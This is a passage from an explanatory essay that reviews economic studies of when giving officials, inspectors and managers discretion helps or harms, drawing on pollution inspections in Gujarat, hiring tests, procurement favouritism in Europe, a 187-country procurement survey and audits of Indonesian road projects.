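Rasul, Rogger and Williams (2018), in *Management and Bureaucratic Effectiveness*, found the same pattern in Ghana, using progress reports on 3,600 projects. This makes it less likely that the Nigerian result was a fluke, but both studies are correlational. A ministry may tighten monitoring because many of its projects were abandoned, or let its staff make more decisions because they are capable. Monitoring would then be associated with failure, and autonomy with success, even if neither affected the projects. Punjab's experiment avoids this problem because the researchers assigned autonomy at random.

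### Choosing which factories to inspect

Discretion can also help an agent decide where to look for wrongdoing. The pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat has too few inspectors to visit every factory as often as the rules require, so it chooses which ones to visit. It could use this freedom to find the worst polluters or to avoid inspecting factories it favors.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with the regulator on an experiment that doubled the inspection rate at some plants and assigned the extra inspections at random. According to J-PAL's summary of the same name, the trial covered 960 heavily polluting plants, 481 of them in the treatment group. Each treatment plant was due an inspection in the first quarter of the year and had about a two-in-three chance of another in each later quarter.

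In an earlier version of the study, Duflo and colleagues reported that extra inspections made the regulator more than twice as likely to cite a plant for breaking pollution limits. But the plants became only slightly more compliant. The regulator seems to have reserved expensive penalties for extreme polluters, and random inspections were less likely to find them. The researchers estimated that an average inspection cost a plant only about half as much in the treatment group as in the control group.

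Duflo and colleagues then used a statistical model to work out how the regulator chose its targets. They found that half the plants got less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might get ten. In their simulations, inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections.

The regulator achieved this despite having poor information about how much each plant polluted. To see how, suppose one plant in ten is an extreme polluter. Ten random visits will find one on average, while an inspector whose suspicions are wrong seven times out of ten will find three in the same number of visits.

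The threefold difference is less certain than the experimental result because it depends on the model. The experiment added random inspections to those the regulator was already choosing, rather than comparing equal numbers of each, so the weak effect could partly reflect diminishing returns from visiting the same plants more often. The result shows that any favouritism was not bad enough to make the inspectors' choices worse than random selection, but it does not show that the inspectors were honest.

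### Managers who overrule a test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, found a case in which people would have done better to trust a simple rule. They studied 15 companies hiring for low-skilled service jobs, where many workers soon quit. The companies introduced a test that rated applicants on how well they were likely to do. Managers saw the ratings but could still hire whomever they wanted. Workers hired after the test was introduced stayed about 15 percent longer.

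Hoffman and colleagues found that managers who overruled a hiring test more often ended up with workers who left sooner, even when the managers had similar applicants to choose from. A manager who interviews an applicant may notice something that the test missed. But if managers had overruled the test only for good reasons, the workers hired by those who overruled it more often should have stayed at least as long as other managers' workers. The researchers concluded that many of these managers were biased or mistaken.

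Hoffman and colleagues looked for evidence that managers were accepting shorter service in exchange for more productive workers, and found none. They did not randomly forbid managers to overrule the test, so they could not directly observe the effect of a ban. The result may also be specific to this kind of job. A company can test thousands of applicants for similar jobs and learn which answers predict who will stay, but it cannot do that when it hires one manager to open a branch in a new market.

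### Contracts for friends

European governments usually let officials make small purchases with little formality but require open competition for contracts above a set value. Contracts just below that limit should otherwise resemble those just above it, so comparing them tests the effect of giving officials discretion.

Szucs (2024), in *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement*, studied a Hungarian reform that let officials use a less formal procedure for contracts below a certain value. Many contracts were valued just below the limit, which suggests that officials set the values to avoid an auction. Szucs found that discretion raised prices, led officials to choose less productive contractors, and benefited firms with political connections.

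The cluster of contracts below the limit is good evidence that officials wanted more discretion, but it makes the effects of discretion harder to measure. An official who lowers a contract's value to avoid an auction may already plan to give the contract to a friend, so contracts on the two sides of the limit are not comparable. Szucs used the timing of the reform and a model of officials' choices to correct for this, and the estimates depend partly on that model.

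*The Cost of Favoritism in Public Procurement* (Baranek and Titl, 2024) estimated that favouritism towards politically connected firms in the Czech Republic raised the price of a contract by 6 percent of its estimated cost, with no gain in quality. This counts against the idea that officials choose firms they know because those firms do better work. *Discretion and political favoritism* (Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus, 2025) compared construction contracts before and after Czech reforms in 2012 and 2016 that changed the limits. It also found contracts clustering around the limits, and reported that restricting discretion lowered prices.

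Discretion does not always have this effect in Europe. *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance* (Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo, 2018) found that discretion in Italian public works made the same firm more likely to win repeatedly, but the projects turned out no worse, and perhaps better. A firm that keeps winning may have a friend in the procurement office, or it may be doing good work because it wants the next contract. An outsider who sees only the list of winners cannot tell which.

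### Procurement laws in 187 countries

*Public Procurement in Law and Practice* (Bosio, Djankov and colleagues, 2022) presents a model in which discretion helps in some places and harms in others, depending on how much officials care about the public and how hard it is to hide a bribe.

Suppose an outside firm can build a road for 60 and a local firm can build it for 70, and the government will pay at most 100. In the auction that Bosio and colleagues consider, the lower bidder wins and receives the amount of the other bid, so the outside firm gets 70. If the road is worth 150 whichever firm builds it, the public gains 80.

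An official with discretion can exclude the outside firm by claiming that its work is poor. The local firm is then paid 100, and the public gains only 50. The local firm makes a profit of 30 and can use some of it to bribe the official. But suppose the outside firm's work really is poor, and its road would be worth only 110. The public would then gain 40 if the auction went ahead and 50 if the official excluded the firm. The law cannot allow only the honest exclusions, because quality is not verifiable.

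Bosio and colleagues compared this model with a survey that asked more than 1,200 lawyers, builders and officials in 187 countries how their government would buy $2.5 million of road resurfacing. They used the answers to score how far each country's laws restricted officials' discretion, how far officials restricted themselves in practice, and how good the results were. Countries with stricter laws did not get better results overall. When the researchers split the countries by level of education, which they used as a rough measure of how capable the government was, stricter laws were associated with better results in the less educated countries and somewhat worse results in the more educated ones.

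This pattern fits the model, but the evidence is fairly weak. The difference between the two groups of countries was not statistically significant at the usual level. Countries may also pass strict laws because they already have a corruption problem, which would make the laws look less effective than they are.

Stricter practice, unlike stricter law, was associated with better results almost everywhere. In the more educated countries, officials tended to be more restrained than the law required, for example by publishing documents that they could have kept private. So good officials with more legal freedom may still buy things in a fairly rule-bound way. However, the survey's questions about practice and results overlap, so a strong relationship between the answers is not surprising. For example, one question asks whether agencies avoid writing specifications that suit a particular bidder,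 and another asks how often they interpret the selection criteria to favour a particular bidder.

This study and the Punjab experiment looked at different kinds of restriction, so their results can both hold even though Pakistan is in the less educated group, where stricter laws went with better results. Many of the laws in the survey require officials to advertise a contract, accept all qualified bidders or publish the result, which lets rival firms and the public see what is happening. The rule in Punjab gave one more official the power to block a payment, and so a chance to ask for a bribe. Requiring open competition may therefore help a government with corrupt officials, while requiring another official's approval may make things worse.

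### Better information and better checks

An agent's knowledge is valuable to the principal only if it is better than what the rule would use instead and the agent wants to use it for the principal. The Gujarat regulator knew little about pollution, but its guesses only had to be better than a lottery. The hiring managers had met the applicants, but they had to do better than a test designed for the purpose, and often didn't. The Hungarian officials may have known their contractors very well, but that would make their favouritism easier, since they would know which specification or procedure would help a friend.

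The Punjab results leave open whether a government should remove biased monitors or improve them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested the second option, again in Gujarat. Factories there had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution, so an auditor who reported the truth could lose a customer, and many reported readings just below the legal limit. In the experiment, some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor who was paid from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat the measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and their factories reduced their pollution.

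This reform gave the auditors a reason to be honest without giving them any new power over the factories. Bandiera and colleagues propose something similar for Punjab, but did not test it. Monitors would check purchases afterwards and receive a share of the total savings. An officer would have less reason to bribe them because they couldn't veto the purchase. Every group in the experiment was audited at the end of the year, so the experiment does not show whether the officers with autonomy would have bought as cheaply if they had not expected an audit.

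Other evidence suggests that later audits do matter. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. The government normally audited about 4 percent of such projects. Olken told some villages in advance that the government was certain to audit theirs, and had engineers estimate what each road had really cost to build. The certainty of an audit reduced the share of spending that went missing by about 8 percentage points. But officials in villages that expected an audit gave more of the construction jobs to their relatives, a benefit that was harder for an auditor to object to than missing materials.
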